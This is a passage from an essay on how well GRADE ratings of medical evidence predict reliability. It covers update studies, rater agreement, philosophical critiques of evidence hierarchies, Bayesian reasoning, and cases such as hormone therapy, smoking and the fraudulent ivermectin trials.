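Effect sizes also changed less in the high-certainty reviews. Their typical estimate changed by a factor of 1.06, which would take an odds ratio of 0.60 to about 0.57 or 0.64. At the other certainty levels, the typical factor ranged from 1.12 to 1.33. A factor of 1.33 would take the same odds ratio to about 0.45 or 0.80.

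Highly rated estimates held up much more often here than in the earlier study, but the test was also easier. To count towards the 93%, a result had to keep its direction and significance, whereas Gartlehner and colleagues also required it to stay a similar size. The updates probably also added less new evidence. Djulbegovic and colleagues, in a 2022 study of Cochrane updates from the same period, counted 1,814 trials in 207 original reviews and 2,403 in the updated versions, an average of fewer than three new trials per review. In 71 cases the update added only one. In the rewinding study, by contrast, the documents had to match the result of a much larger body of evidence.

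Following ordinary updates includes topics on which the evidence never became strong, so it gives a better idea of what a user should expect from a published rating. Rating the evidence as it stood at an earlier date tests every estimate against much stronger later evidence, and the raters could not know the later results. Neither design removes shared bias, because the later evidence usually comes from the same kind of study as the earlier evidence.

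### Are there really four levels?

The table supports a split between high-certainty evidence and everything else. Evidence rated very low was as stable as evidence rated moderate, and the intervals for the lower three levels overlap almost entirely. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2024) conclude that high-certainty evidence is trustworthy and that evidence at the other levels "may be equally prone to being unstable". If they are right, an assistant that rated evidence "moderate" rather than "very low" would tell users little about whether the results will last.

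Other analyses of the same 150 reviews show clearer differences among the lower levels. When the researchers counted limitations, such as risk of bias or imprecision, instead of using the final grade, stability fell from 93.2% with no limitations to 74.5% with one, 68.2% with two and 61.5% with three. A follow-up by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents …*, ignored statistical significance and measured how often the updated odds ratio stayed within 10% of the original. That probability fell almost linearly, by about 20% with each step down in the rating.

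The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. A few small trials might give an odds ratio of 0.70 with an interval that easily includes no effect. If an update moves the ratio to 0.90 and the interval still includes no effect, the result counts as stable because its direction and significance haven't changed. With a 10% margin, it would count as changed. Very low certainty evidence often consists of such trials, so the table may make it look more reliable than it is.

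Even so, a straight line through four points is weak evidence that the four levels are evenly spaced in reliability. With a stricter margin of 5%, the line was less clear, but high-certainty estimates were still about twice as likely as the rest to stay within the margin (53% against 25%). The evidence for distinguishing high certainty from the lower three levels is fairly strong. The order of those three is plausible, but we don't know how much reliability a result loses at each step.

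A low rating also doesn't indicate whether an estimate is too high or too low. In the 2022 study, Djulbegovic and colleagues looked at reviews whose rating had changed between versions. They found no systematic change in effect size, either in the 33 reviews that rose from low or very low to moderate or high or in the 16 that moved the other way. With so few reviews, the comparison could have missed a real difference. Still, the researchers had expected one, because earlier research had linked particular flaws to exaggerated benefits. For instance, trials with inadequate or unclear blinding had exaggerated effects by 13% on average.

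They suggest that adding up deductions, as GRADE does, hides the pattern. Poor blinding tends to make an estimate too favourable, while a small sample can push it either way, yet each may lower the rating by one level. Two results can therefore have the same low rating although only one is likely to be inflated. A user who hears that the evidence for a supplement is "low certainty" may assume that its benefit is smaller than the studies report. The assistant would have to check the reasons for the rating to know whether that is a fair assumption.

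### Testing the starting rule

Both studies relied on reviews of randomised trials, so they can't show whether GRADE is right to start non-randomised evidence two levels lower. Researchers have tested that rule by comparing randomised and non-randomised studies of the same questions.

The broadest comparison is a Cochrane review by Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*. It covers 47 earlier reviews that compared randomised trials with observational studies, 34 of which supplied data for the main analysis. For each, the team divided the relative effect found in the trials by the one found in the observational studies, so a ratio of 1 would mean they agreed. The pooled ratio was 1.08, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.15. If observational studies gave a relative risk of 0.75, a ratio of 1.08 would mean that trials gave 0.81. The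 ratio was slightly higher for drugs, at 1.12. These ratios don't show how much observational studies exaggerate benefits, because they don't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

The reviews varied considerably around that small average. In 11 of the 34 reviews, the two kinds of study disagreed on average, and I² was 69%, so chance did not explain most of the variation between reviews. Toews and colleagues applied GRADE to their own result and rated it low, deducting one level for this inconsistency and another for risk of bias in the reviews they used.

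An assistant needs to distinguish an average from a single case because users normally ask about one treatment. Suppose observational studies overstate the relative risk by 30% for half of all treatments and understate it by the same factor for the other half. The errors cancel, so the average ratio is exactly 1. But for a treatment with a true relative risk of 0.80, an observational study would give either 1.04, which suggests slight harm, or 0.62, which suggests a large benefit.

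Results for drugs are somewhat similar. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) took 346 meta-analyses that had pooled randomized and nonrandomized studies, and analyzed each kind separately. The average ratio between the two estimates was 0.95 (interval 0.89 to 1.02), so there was no clear overall difference. Yet in 130 of the meta-analyses (37.6%), the two kinds of study led to different statistical conclusions about the drug. In 54 (15.6%), the estimates differed by more than chance could readily explain.

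The 37.6% probably overstates the problem. If the trials are small and the observational studies large, one set may reach statistical significance and the other may not, even when their estimates are almost the same. The 15.6% may understate it, because a real disagreement may not show up in a small set of studies. But if the test used the usual 5% cut-off, chance alone would have produced about 17 disagreements, roughly a third of the number found. It would also help to know how often two sets of randomised trials on the same question disagree, because some of the scatter might come from differences in patients or doses, which randomisation would not remove.

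The NHMRC gives non-randomised trials, in which researchers choose who gets the treatment without using chance, a starting rating of high. In the drug comparison, Salcher-Konrad and colleagues found that randomised studies gave effects 19% smaller on average than non-randomised experimental studies. The results of the two types differed in a consistent direction as well as being scattered, which counts against starting both at the same level.

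Observational studies of nutrition can be confounded because people who eat well also tend to differ in income, exercise and much else. In *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (2025), researchers paired 64 trials with cohort studies that asked a closely similar question. In the 54 pairs that reported risks, the ratio between the two results averaged 1.00, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.10. This agreement is striking because the researchers judged 47.9% of the cohort studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly for not controlling properly for important confounders. Perhaps the confounding pushed different studies in different directions, or was smaller than the researchers feared. When pairs disagreed, the risk-of-bias judgements tended to matter more than how closely the two questions matched.

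These comparisons support a more limited version of the starting rule. They give an assistant reason to be less certain about any one observational estimate, and GRADE rates certainty, but they give it no reason to assume that the estimate is too large or to shrink it by a standard amount. To find out whether the penalty should be two levels, researchers would need to check whether observational evidence rated low holds up about as well as randomised evidence that raters have marked down to low. The comparisons also cover only questions that both kinds of study have addressed, and observational studies may do worse where nobody has been able to run a trial.

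### How often raters agree

A rating can't predict much if it depends on who assigned it. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group completed two training exercises and rated the evidence for 16 outcomes. They first gave an overall impression, then worked through GRADE. Reliability between two raters, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the working group members. The experts' unaided impressions were no more consistent than the students', which is good evidence that the procedure itself helped.

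Adding raters raised reliability further, to 0.74–0.80 with three and 0.79–0.84 with four. These gains match the standard formula for averaging independent ratings, which implies a reliability of about 0.5 to 0.55 for one person's rating. That is close to the 0.56 that Gartlehner and colleagues reported for their professional reviewers. Having randomly paired raters agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability. Averaging lets independent errors cancel, while in a discussion one person may persuade the other.

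Ratings in real reviews can be much less consistent. In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues had pairs of experienced reviewers apply GRADE to three reviews from their own research centre, making 111 assessments. They measured agreement mainly with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each call 80% of outcomes low and 20% moderate. They would agree 68% of the time even if they assigned those labels at random, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

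| Review | Risk of bias | Consistency | Precision | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for bronchiolitis | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Rotator cuff tears | 33% agreement | 0.37 | 0.19 | 58% agreement |
| Pain after hip fracture | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The percentages are raw agreement, reported where kappa could not be calculated because a rater gave every item the same answer. Agreement on precision was weak in all three reviews, although precision looks like the most mathematical part of GRADE. The reviewers had trouble deciding how large a sample needed to be and how small an effect would still matter to patients. When there was no meta-analysis, they had no pooled confidence interval to compare with a threshold. Core GRADE now gives more explicit instructions on these points, so agreement may have improved since 2012.

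Non-randomised studies caused further problems. Reviewers had scored the cohort studies from 0 to 9 on a separate quality scale and then had to convert a range of scores into a low, medium or high risk of bias for the whole group. They also disagreed about whether a careful cohort study should start on the same level as a weak one, and whether "very low" suited a single poor study or only no evidence at all. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues likewise found, in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, that agreement varied with the complexity of the evidence. Agreement can also vary with the reviewers. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review that used GRADE, one reviewer's kappa was 0.50 with one colleague, 0.75 with another and 1.00 with a third. Anyone who scores a language model against human ratings has to account for this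 disagreement, since a model can't match two people who gave different answers.

Training can greatly increase agreement between raters, at least for some of the judgements that go into a rating. In *Effect of standardized training*, inexperienced raters used Cochrane's tool for judging risk of bias in trials. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.38 for pairs with minimal training and from 0.93 to 1.00 for pairs with standardised training. But this agreement doesn't show that the trained raters were right. If one group of reviewers learns to call a study high risk after one failed item and another learns to require three, reviewers will agree within each group, but the two groups will rate many of the same studies differently.

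## Is it sound to rank evidence by study design?

Disputes about evidence hierarchies often depend on what "stronger" means. *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (Jerkert, 2021) distinguishes four things someone could mean by saying that randomised trials provide stronger evidence than cohort studies.

| Reading of "stronger" | What it claims | Jerkert's view |
|---|---|---|
| Without overlap | Any trial, however poor, beats any cohort study, however good | Untenable, because quality varies so much within each design |
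| Other things equal | A trial beats a cohort study that matches it in every other respect | Hard to apply, because real trials and cohort studies differ in several ways at once |
| Typically | A trial usually beats a cohort study | Plausible, and the best fit for GRADE |
| Ideally | The best feasible trial beats the best feasible cohort study | Plausible, but no guide to flawed studies |

Supporters of evidence-based medicine have sometimes written as though they held the first view. One of their textbooks advised readers to stop reading a study if it wasn't randomised and go on to the next. Jerkert thinks this may be reasonable advice for a doctor with a couple of minutes, but not for a panel with months. GRADE is incompatible with the first view, since raters can lower trials and raise observational studies until the observational studies rank higher.

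The typical advantage of one study design over another can't settle which of two particular studies is better, just as knowing that men are typically taller than women doesn't help you decide which of two people in front of you is taller. An assistant that has seen only the abstracts of a trial and a cohort study has some reason to lean towards the trial. But if it then reads both papers and finds that the trial lost a third of its patients while the cohort study kept track of nearly everyone, it has to compare the flaws of those two studies, and the usual ranking of designs doesn't show which flaws are worse. Jerkert also points out that the ranking gives no rule for combining the two results.

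The choice of reading also affects which data are relevant. A comparison of trials and observational studies of every quality is relevant to the third reading but hardly to the fourth. Defenders of hierarchies can fall back on the fourth reading when such a comparison goes against them, but that reading is little help to people who must use imperfect studies.

### Ideal trials and real ones

Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, grants for the sake of argument that an ideal trial may deserve the top place, but objects that nobody makes decisions with ideal trials. He describes RECORD, a trial of rosiglitazone that the diabetes drug's manufacturer began after smaller trials suggested that the drug caused heart disease and death. The main outcome was hospital admission or death from any cardiovascular cause, which probably included many events unrelated to the drug. Participants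 were 99% white and had heart attacks at about 40% of the rate of comparable people outside the trial.

A broad outcome can hide a serious harm. Suppose a drug raises heart attacks from 10 to 15 per 1,000 patients, and the trial's outcome also includes 90 other events per 1,000 that the drug does not affect. The total rises only from 100 to 105, so a 50% increase in heart attacks appears as a 5% increase in the outcome. GRADE raters could lower the rating for indirectness, because neither the outcome nor the patients match the question, so the example is a stronger objection to a simple pyramid than to GRADE.

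Stegenga also argues that different questions call for different hierarchies. Researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, and most serious harms are discovered through observational reports after a drug is on sale. Jerkert thinks the relevant difference is whether researchers specified the outcome in advance. A trial that counts survivors also counts deaths, so that benefit and that harm can't need different hierarchies. But a trial is much less useful for discovering a side effect that nobody thought to look for.

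Stegenga argues that GRADE's upgrades and downgrades do not fully answer these objections, because users still start from a single property, randomisation, and can move only a limited distance from there. He adds that a system based on several properties is no longer a hierarchy in the original sense, and that four levels discard information that a detailed scoring tool would keep. Some of these tools cover as many as 35 features of a study.

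To someone who wants accurate ratings, the loss of information matters much more than whether GRADE still counts as a hierarchy. Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, object that inadequate blinding and a high probability of reporting bias each lower a rating by one level, although nobody has shown that they should reduce confidence equally. A scoring tool doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to decide how many points blinding is worth. Stegenga acknowledges that the tools also have problems of their own. An assistant could keep more of the information by giving the reasons for a rating along with the level.

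### What randomisation achieves

Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, argues that randomisation can't balance the groups in every respect, known and unknown, contrary to a common argument for ranking trials highest. Any one trait is unlikely to be badly unbalanced, but indefinitely many traits might affect the outcome. If each of 20 unrelated traits had a 5% chance of serious imbalance, the chance of at least one being seriously unbalanced would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

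The statistician Stephen Senn thinks Worrall is worrying about the wrong quantity. In *Randomization, ratios and rationality* (2012), he explains that researchers need to know how far apart the groups' outcomes could fall by chance, but don't need every trait to be balanced. They can estimate that chance difference from the variation among patients who received the same treatment. If an unknown gene had a large effect on migraine, patients within each group would vary more, and the confidence interval would be wider.

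Senn illustrates this with 300 asthma patients whose lung function depends on 30,000 hidden genetic factors. If researchers divide them at random and give neither group an effective treatment, a 95% confidence interval for the difference has the same chance of including zero, whatever the hidden factors are. In *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, Senn (2018) adds that the usual calculation already allows for imbalance and would be inappropriate if every trait were balanced. This answers Worrall's argument about unknown traits, but it doesn't address problems that arise after randomisation, such as patients dropping out.

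Worrall does accept one argument for randomisation, which he calls "cast-iron". Doctors who choose each patient's treatment may, perhaps without realising it, steer healthier patients towards the one they favour. Random assignment prevents this, but Worrall thinks it does so because it keeps doctors from knowing or choosing the assignment, and that any other method that did the same would be just as good.

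La Caze, Djulbegovic and Senn (2011), in *What does randomisation achieve?*, reply that no such method is available in a cohort study, because patients and their doctors have already chosen the treatment, and matching can rarely remove all the resulting confounding. Worrall's argument therefore supports well-controlled experiments without randomisation more strongly than it supports studies of people who chose to buy a supplement. Even in an experiment, La Caze and colleagues see little reason to avoid randomising when it is easy, since the alternatives need more complicated statistics and extra assumptions.

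In practice, Worrall worries that people dismiss good evidence because it didn't come from a randomised trial. He describes a lung condition that killed more than 80% of newborns given conventional treatment. In the late 1970s, doctors in Michigan began using ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, and over several years fewer than 20% of their patients died. They expected their colleagues to give these results little weight, so they ran a randomised trial. To limit the number of babies who received conventional treatment, they assigned each baby's treatment by drawing a ball from an urn, then added a ball for whichever treatment the result favoured. In the published results, all 11 babies given ECMO lived, and the one baby given conventional treatment died. Some commentators still called for another trial, because only one baby had received conventional treatment.

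According to Blunt, Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who defends evidence-based medicine, has proposed that a study provides good evidence when its effect outweighs the combined effects of plausible confounders. This rule explains how people can know without a trial that parachutes work and that the Heimlich manoeuvre can clear a blocked airway. It is harder to apply to ECMO. Worrall quotes Doll and Peto, who thought that selection bias could easily produce a twofold difference in outcomes but not a tenfold one. Deaths fell at least fourfold with ECMO, so a doctor applying the rule would need to know more, such as whether the hospital had started admitting babies who were less ill. A supplement that appears to reduce emergency visits by 40% would still need a trial under this rule, because confounding could easily produce an effect of that size.

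### From the trial to the patient

Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher, accepts that trials have a special strength but thinks people expect too much of it. *Are RCTs the gold standard?* distinguishes methods that "clinch" a conclusion from those that only "vouch" for it. An ideal trial clinches its conclusion. Suppose that a difference in probability must have a cause, that the two groups are alike in every cause of the outcome except the treatment, and that the outcome is more probable in the treated group. It follows logically that the treatment caused the outcome in at least some participants.

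Methods other than randomized trials can also establish a conclusion if their assumptions hold, but they usually need outside knowledge to support those assumptions. Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, calls trials "self-validating" because random assignment, blinding and large samples provide much of that support within the study. This is a reason to rank trials highly for the question they answer.

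The conclusion covers only some of the people in the trial, though. Suppose that 10% of people need emergency care without the migraine supplement, and that the supplement lowers this risk to 2% in three quarters of them but raises it to 18% in the rest. The average risk with the supplement is 6%, so a trial would find 40 fewer people per 1,000 needing emergency care. In a town where the proportions were reversed, the average would be 14%, or 40 more per 1,000. The trial's result would be correct for its participants, but relying on it in the town would be dangerous.

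Cartwright describes this as the gap between "it works somewhere" and "it will work for us". Understanding why a treatment works can sometimes close that gap. The Heimlich manoeuvre, for example, depends on anatomy that almost everyone shares, so doctors can rely on it well beyond the people they have seen it help. A user can be no more confident in an argument's conclusion than in its weakest assumption, so if she is 95% sure of a trial's result but only 60% sure that it applies to her, she can be at most 60% sure on that basis that the treatment will help her.

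GRADE raters deal with part of this problem under indirectness. Even if they have no concerns, an assistant still has to consider whether the user differs from the participants in a way that matters for this treatment. Observational studies, such as cohort studies, may also have followed people unlike the user, so they help only if their participants resemble the user more closely than the trial's did.

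Deaton and Cartwright argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that the public, and sometimes researchers, trust trials too much compared with other methods. Senn disputes their account of balance but likes their discussion of generalisation much more. An assistant can follow him on both points by treating a good trial as strong evidence about its participants and checking separately whether the result applies to the user.

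### Which hierarchies survive

Blunt examined whether the standard objections defeat every hierarchy or only some, and found that three kinds survive:

- modest readings, such as one offered by La Caze
- systems like GRADE, whose users can adjust a rating under stated conditions
- hierarchies used as rules of thumb, which Howick and others defend

The parachute example refutes the claim that all evidence from experience is weak, but not the claim that such evidence is usually weak, or that it is weak except when the effect is very large.

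Whether an objection succeeds can also depend on how raters word their conclusion. If they consider only clinical studies and find little, they can say that "these studies provide low-certainty evidence" even if there is good evidence of another kind. Saying that "there is little evidence" would be unjustified, because they haven't considered other kinds. An assistant that shortens the first statement to the second introduces an error.

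Blunt found an objection about mechanisms harder for GRADE to accommodate. Federica Russo, Jon Williamson and others argue that establishing a cause in medicine normally takes both a correlation between treatment and outcome and a mechanism that could explain it. GRADE raters can give trials a high rating without considering a mechanism. Blunt suggests that raters could require a plausible mechanism before using the scale, or lower the rating when the mechanism is unclear.

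He concludes that the surviving hierarchies aren't worth keeping. He considers the modest readings too weak to help a doctor choose a treatment. The rules of thumb would need evidence that using them improves care, and he found little. He objects that GRADE's users concentrate on the average effect and leave out how much the effect varies between patients, and why.

That last complaint would be serious for the migraine supplement if the supplement helped most people and harmed the rest. Core GRADE's separate ratings for subgroups partly address it, but reviewers can't use them if the trials never recorded the relevant trait. High-certainty estimates are more stable, which gives an assistant a reason to report a high rating. But this stability doesn't show that patients do better when their doctors use the ratings, which is what Blunt wanted to know.

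### Using all the evidence

A ranking can also lead people to ignore evidence near the bottom. Mercuri and Baigrie (2018), in *What confidence should we have in GRADE?*, argue that a rational thinker uses all the available evidence. They imagine one trial in which a drug cuts strokes by 20% and an equally good trial in which it raises them by 20%. Their example also includes two observational studies showing reductions of 10% and 30%, and laboratory work that explains how the drug would prevent strokes.

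Mercuri and Baigrie ask which of the two trial results a GRADE rating would describe. If the trials were equally precise, raters could pool them and rate the combined estimate, a relative risk of about 0.98. The other evidence is harder to handle. Raters can use laboratory findings to lower a rating, as the World Health Organization panel did with covid-19 antibodies after omicron appeared. But GRADE's criteria for raising a rating don't let them count a well-understood mechanism in a treatment's favour.

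Mercuri and Baigrie prefer Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The simplest way to use it is to start with the odds that a claim is true and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the odds that the migraine supplement works are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Three observational studies then find a benefit, each with a likelihood ratio of only 3. If the studies are independent, the odds become ¼ × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75 to 1, a probability of 87%. If they share a flaw that makes them count as a single study, the odds become ¼ × 3 = 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%.

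Those figures assume either no shared flaw or complete duplication. For a case in between, suppose that without a shared flaw, each study has a 90% chance of finding a benefit if the supplement works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that the three studies have a 10% chance of sharing a flaw that makes them all find a benefit whether or not the supplement works, perhaps because healthier people buy it. The chance of three favourable results is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9³, or 76%, if the supplement works, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³, or 12%, if it doesn't. The combined likelihood ratio is about 6 instead of 27.

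| Evidence | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| Three independent studies | 87% |
| Three studies that count as one | 43% |
| Three studies with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | 60% |
| A fourth study open to the same flaw | 62% |
| Instead, a fourth study with the same likelihood ratio of 3 but not open to that flaw | 82% |

The second row supports Mercuri and Baigrie. An assistant that discarded all three studies for being observational would leave its probability estimate at 20% when it should be 87%. The next two rows support people who distrust even large numbers of observational studies. Even a small chance of a shared flaw removes much of the apparent certainty. With a 10% chance of such a flaw, no number of agreeing studies of the same kind could raise the probability above 71%.

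The last row shows why a trial can be so valuable after several observational studies. Random assignment removes the flaw those studies may share, so even a small trial adds a lot. But a laboratory study with a likelihood ratio of 3 would add just as much if the flaw did not affect it. The value of new evidence depends on whether it could be wrong for the same reason as the old, and an assistant can't learn that from a fixed order of study designs.

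Bayesian reasoning requires someone to choose the starting odds and likelihood ratios and to decide whether the studies are independent. A user who wants the supplement to work could choose generously at each step and reach 87% without making an arithmetic mistake. GRADE was partly meant to control this weakness. It has no explicit starting odds, so a sceptic and an enthusiast can at least discuss the same rating.

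But leaving out the starting odds can lead to strange results. Mercuri and Baigrie cite a randomised trial in which retroactive prayer, said for patients after the event, apparently shortened their fevers and hospital stays. A rater who followed GRADE literally would start at high certainty and perhaps drop to moderate because the data were sparse. If the rater instead started with odds of one to a million, a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise them only to one to 50,000. An assistant could report the rating and add that the claim conflicts with much established physics and biology.

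### How much evidence is enough

An assistant can't decide what to recommend from a probability alone, even an accurate one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence people need depends on the consequences of being wrong. Blunt applies the argument to medical grading in *Strength of Recommendation*. A doctor might recommend aspirin for a headache on weak evidence, but should need far stronger evidence to recommend amputating a leg.

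A treatment is worth recommending when the probability that it works exceeds harm ÷ (harm + benefit), where "harm" is the loss if it fails and "benefit" is the gain if it succeeds. If a supplement wastes a little money when it fails and its benefit when it works is four times that loss, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If a failed operation does nine times as much harm as a successful one does good, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. A 43% probability of success would therefore be enough to recommend the supplement, but 87% would not be enough to recommend the operation.

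Blunt criticises GRADE for turning the quality of evidence into the strength of a recommendation. This is too harsh on current GRADE, because panels weigh other things besides certainty. His objection has more force against panels' usual reluctance to make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Weak evidence can justify firm advice when a treatment is cheap and safe and the possible benefit is large. Mercuri and colleagues complain that GRADE gives no clear way to combine certainty with costs, harms and patients' preferences. A fixed conversion from grade to advice would be clearer, but it would ignore differences in how serious a mistake would be, which Rudner thought should matter.

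GRADE's levels come without probabilities, so an assistant can't compare "low" with a threshold of 20% or 90%, but it can still ask what the user stands to lose. One person may want to add a safe, inexpensive supplement to her migraine treatment, while another wants to take it instead of a prescribed drug that controls his attacks. The same low rating could support her trying the supplement cautiously and him staying on the prescribed drug.

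## When have evidence rankings misled people?

Evidence rankings have misled people both when their rules didn't suit the case and when people misinterpreted a sound rating. Critics of hierarchies tend to focus on the first problem. Rankings have also sometimes been right when doctors' informal judgement was wrong, and hormone therapy is the best-known example.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

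Observational studies suggested that taking hormone pills after the menopause cut heart attacks by 40–50%, which seemed plausible because oestrogen improves cholesterol levels. Undark's *Are Evidence-Based Medicine and Public Health Incompatible?* (2024) recounts how rigorous experiments then linked the pills to heart attacks and breast cancer in some women. In the largest, the Women's Health Initiative, US researchers randomly assigned about 16,600 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a dummy pill. They stopped the trial early, in 2002, and reported 29% more heart disease in the hormone group, or about 7 extra cases a year per 10,000 women.

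A rater applying today's GRADE rules to the observational studies would have started with a rating of low. The apparent effect barely reached the halving of risk that can justify a higher rating, and women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier than women who didn't, so the rater might well have lowered the rating to very low. Doctors would then have read that hormones *may* prevent heart disease, a much weaker claim than many of them made to their patients. Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic argue in *Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?* that firm advice built on weak evidence often leads to harm, and hormone therapy fits that pattern. A rater who gave extra credit for the cholesterol finding, as some philosophers would like, would have ended up further from the truth.

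The trial then misled some people too. Its participants were 63 on average, whereas many women who consider hormones are around 50 and want relief from hot flushes. Undark describes the current picture as more nuanced, and treatment appears safe and even beneficial for some women. The trial deserved a high rating for women like its participants, but some readers applied the average result to everyone, overlooking Cartwright's distinction between what holds "somewhere" and what holds for "us".

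### Smoking and lung cancer

Smoking is the standard example used against ranking randomised trials highest, since nobody could ethically assign teenagers to smoke for 40 years. No formal hierarchy delayed action on smoking, because the US Surgeon General concluded that it causes lung cancer in men in 1964, 15 years before the Canadian task force published its levels of evidence. But the reasoning behind such hierarchies had already been used to question the link. In the 1950s R. A. Fisher, the statistician who had introduced randomised experiments, suggested that some inherited trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

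In an early study of smoking, published in 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male hospital patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The odds ratio is (647 × 27) ÷ (622 × 2), or about 14. That is far above GRADE's fivefold threshold, so raters could raise the evidence two levels, from low to high. Heavier smokers also had more cancer, which would justify raising it again, but high is already the top level. GRADE users cite smoking as the model case for rating up, as *Impact of maternal reproductive factors on cancer risks of offspring* does in explaining its methods.

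The fivefold threshold rests on modelling which, according to Guyatt and colleagues, shows that confounders are very unlikely to produce effects so large. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues had published a version of this argument in 1959, in reply to Fisher. If smoking were harmless and a hidden trait caused all the extra cancer, the trait would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers to give them ten times the risk of non-smokers. Even if 80% of smokers and only 5% of non-smokers carried it, the trait would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by 31, and nobody has found such a trait. By contrast, ordinary differences in wealth, exercise and health could together produce the 40–50% reduction credited to hormones.

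So GRADE separates the two cases correctly, but raters using it might have been slow to rate the smoking evidence highly. Doll and Hill relied on hospital patients to remember how much they had smoked, and a strict rater in 1950 could have deducted a level for that. Under Core GRADE, that deduction would have ruled out rating up and left the evidence at very low, even though lapses of memory could hardly produce an odds ratio of 14. The scheme would be at fault here. Cohort studies later in the decade removed the worry about memory by recording people's smoking before they fell ill. A plain pyramid is worse because it has no rule for moving evidence up, so the evidence linking smoking to cancer would always rank below any small trial.

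### Ivermectin

Early in the pandemic, small trials suggested that ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, also prevented covid infections and deaths, and reviewers pooled their results. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022) describes one website's analysis of 29 studies, which gave a relative risk of 0.33 with a narrow interval. A reader who followed the evidence pyramid would have trusted this result, although a two-thirds reduction in risk would have been extraordinary.

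Several of the ivermectin studies were very bad, and at least one was probably not a real trial. Elgazzar and colleagues, in Egypt, reported 2 deaths in one ivermectin group and 20 in a comparison group. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin*, people who obtained the raw data found patients who had apparently died before the trial began, and repeated blocks of four patients that looked copied and pasted. The preprint's server withdrew it in July 2021. ScienceAlert reported that covid-19 patients around the world had received millions of doses of ivermectin by the time these problems came out.

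Fraud was only part of the problem. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* sorted the prevention trials by trustworthiness. The relative risks below are calculated from its counts.

| Trial | Judgement | Outcome | Ivermectin | Comparison | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgazzar, Egypt | Potential fraud | Confirmed infection | 2.0% | 10.0% | 0.20 |
| Shoumann, Egypt | High risk of bias | Symptomatic infection | 7.4% | 58.4% | 0.13 |
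| Chahla, Argentina | High risk of bias | Confirmed infection | 3.4% | 21.4% | 0.16 |
| Seet, Singapore | Some concerns | Confirmed infection | 14.6% | 13.7% (vitamin C) | 1.06 |
| Seet, Singapore | Some concerns | Symptomatic infection | 8.0% | 14.8% (vitamin C) | 0.54 |

The three weakest trials all found reductions of at least 80%. The Singapore trial found no reduction in confirmed infections, though fewer people had symptoms. A reviewer who dropped only the suspected fraud would have kept two other results that were just as hard to believe.

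GRADE raters did fairly well on ivermectin for COVID-19. According to *Ivermectin under scrutiny*, the first systematic review on the subject claimed a significant reduction in deaths but rated its own evidence very low. Cruciani and colleagues say in their *Correction* that they had also rated the evidence low or very low before they learned that the Elgazzar preprint had been withdrawn. The people who announced a benefit mostly ignored these ratings.

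Still, those raters were partly lucky, because they had marked the trials down for weak methods, and a forger can describe perfect ones. The usual checklists don't require raters to ask whether a trial took place. Medical Xpress (2021) reports a proposal by Lawrence, Sheldrick and colleagues that reviewers should exclude any trial whose researchers won't share data on individual patients. *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022) is a reply whose full title adds that such analyses should not be dismissed yet. The proposed rule would have helped with Elgazzar, since the trial's raw data exposed its problems, but it would also exclude many honest older trials whose data nobody can now recover.

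Some of ivermectin's apparent benefit may have come from treating a different disease. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* pooled 12 trials with 3,901 patients and found that the effect on deaths varied with how common a parasitic worm, *Strongyloides*, was in the region. Ivermectin kills the worm, which can become deadly in patients who take steroids for covid-19. If so, the evidence is indirect for most users, who don't have worms. A later and larger meta-analysis, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, found a relative risk of death of 0.94 in hospital patients, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.20.

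### Retracted trials in systematic reviews

Ivermectin drew unusual scrutiny, but most bad trials don't, and they can stay in reviews for years. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025), known as VITALITY, Xu, Fan and colleagues looked for meta-analyses that had used any of 1,330 retracted randomised trials. They found 4,095, in 847 systematic reviews. They were able to replicate 3,902 of these and recalculated each result without the retracted trials.

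| What changed | Share of meta-analyses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% | 6.8–10.1% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% | 14.2–17.9% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% | 2.5–5.2% |
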